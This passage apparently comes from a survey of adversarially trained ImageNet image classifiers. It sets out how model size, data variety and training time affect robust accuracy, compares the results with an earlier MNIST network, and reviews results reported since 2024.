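The model also resists attacks that its training didn't include. It was adversarially trained only under an ℓ∞ budget but scored 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, where the best earlier model of this kind scored 56.2%. The 2017 MNIST network lost most of its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Large-scale training therefore seems to have given the ImageNet model a more general defense than the MNIST network's threshold filters.

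### Separating size, data and training time

The record model was larger than its predecessors and was trained on more samples and more varied images. Wang and colleagues also trained smaller models that help to partly separate the effects of these changes. The scores below are for 20-step PGD at 4/255. "Samples" means the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats. The second stage used 38.4 million samples in every row.

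| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Samples (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mistakes caused by the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 | 76.5% | 54.9% | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 19.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 |
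| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 18.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2,560 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5,120 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1 |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to the larger ViT-L raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Moving to the even larger ViT-H took more than three times as much computation and added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million images, the same step added 2.2 points, even though ViT-H trained on smaller images in the first stage. Bigger networks evidently need more images to justify the extra computation, as the scaling formula for CIFAR-10 also implies.

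The effect of more varied data is clearest for ViT-L. Adding ImageNet-21K without increasing the number of samples raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Tripling the number of samples on this larger dataset then raised it to 58.3%. Wang and colleagues had found only small gains from training ViT-L longer on ImageNet alone, so variety and training time seem to help most together.

These three changes (a larger network, more varied images and longer training) account for 5.8 of the 15.7 points between the first and last rows. The other 9.9 points came from steps that changed at least two things at once, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Of the 15.7 points, 10.3 came from higher clean accuracy and 5.4 from fewer mistakes caused by the attack. Better resistance to the attack matters more towards the end of the series, since the attack caused 18.3 points of error with LAION-400M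 but only 15.1 with DataComp-1B.

The best architecture can also change with scale. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. A ranking of architectures from small experiments may therefore not hold in large ones.

There is little sign that robustness has stopped improving with scale, but the last increase in network size brought only a small gain. With the full training schedule, ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and ViT-g/14 reached 71.0%, with the same clean accuracy. ViT-g/14 took 60% more computation, and a gain of 1.2 points on 5,000 test images is only modest evidence that it is better.

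### Results since 2024

No ImageNet score above 71.0% at 4/255 seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the collection of Croce and colleagues, which doesn't include the AdvXL models, the top model leads the 2023 Swin-L by only six of the 5,000 test images. The latest robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's July 2026 survey are from 2024.

There is also very little evidence about larger perturbation budgets. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained at 4/255, scored 30.4% at 8/255, so a network trained at 8/255 might do better. Wang and colleagues report ℓ∞ results for their record model only at 4/255.

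Nobody appears to have run a controlled scaling study on both MNIST and ImageNet that uses the same type of network and training method and varies model size, data and training time separately. The record ImageNet model had about 300 times as many parameters as the 2017 MNIST network and 20,000 times as many training images, but its robust accuracy is 18 points lower. That comparison can't show how much further ImageNet models would improve with scale, or how well MNIST classifiers would do with modern training.
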